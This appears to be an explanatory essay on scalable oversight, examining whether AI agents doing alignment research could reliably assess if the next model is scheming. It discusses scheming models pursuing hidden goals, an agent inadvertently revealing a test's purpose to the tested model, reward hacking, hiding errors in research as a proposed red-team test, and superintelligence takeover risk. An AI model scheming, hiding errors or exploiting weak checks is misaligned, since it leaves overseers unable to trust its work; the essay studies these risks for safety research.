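The agent in UK AISI's sketch might do alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This would extend the chain of supervisors, because each generation of agents would help study whether the next one is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers would use the results to estimate the probability that it is. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

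Some errors would occur within individual studies. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents may later invent their own measures of safety, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that relies on it.

Other errors can arise when developers combine studies that are each sound. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming starts at 50 percent, and ten papers each cut the odds of scheming by a factor of three. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent, and a hundred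 more papers based on the same theory would not lower it.

In much of science, later work corrects such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. This is a serious problem for the premise that the setting tolerates errors. Even if an agent only writes papers, a single error in one of them could lead to such a release if developers use that paper to decide whether to trust the next system.

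Debate and decomposition may not solve the problem of combining evidence. A proof's conclusion follows if every step is right, but each part of a safety assessment gives a probability, and the conclusion depends on how the errors in different parts are related. Developers could add a question about shared assumptions, but answering it takes the same kind of difficult judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that a group of papers can be related in ways that comparing them in pairs wouldn't reveal.

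One of their proposals is to have an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its success would determine the first agent's score. People would have much less to read. But this score rewards reproducing the original conclusions faithfully, including any mistakes they share, so people would still have to find those mistakes.

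In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge research plans. They asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals was better, let them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. A human researcher would agree with the final preference on an estimated 77 percent of the resulting 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 percent. With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time.

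The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research turned out to be more useful. A model could lose points for noticing a problem the experts had missed. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, the result is a reason not to let current models choose safety research without close human supervision.

AI systems do better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced them. Public tests for these problems already existed, so the agents could see whether a method was working. Nobody has such a test for whether a body of evidence justifies trusting a more capable system.

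The plan still has influential supporters, partly because the alternatives look weak. Christiano, who helped invent both amplification and debate, said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves, and people would then have to judge whether it was right.

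### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of plans to build superintelligence, and Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

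Yudkowsky's published case rests partly on speed. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, noting that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. They expect superintelligence built with anything like current understanding to cause human extinction, and they call for governments to prevent it. Speed is a strong objection to a chain of supervisors because each link needs a system only slightly more capable than the last and enough time to check it. If AI passed through the human range in a year, developers might test very few links before they could no longer judge the results.

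Irving's published work suggests a conditional answer. The safety case sketch he co-wrote describes steady progress on the missing techniques as both possible and valuable. It also suggests that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each had flaws, and that early systems under tight restrictions could do essential research before more dangerous ones arrive. But that research would have to be reliable, and Irving also co-wrote the paper warning that it might not be. The argument from speed is also limited because governments or companies could slow development to allow time for checking. Bensinger and colleagues themselves believe that a strong enough policy response could avert catastrophe.

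Neither man's published work treats current methods as sufficient. They disagree about whether institutions like today's can fill the gaps in time, and existing experiments can't settle the question. Irving has written that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find any is little reassurance. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.
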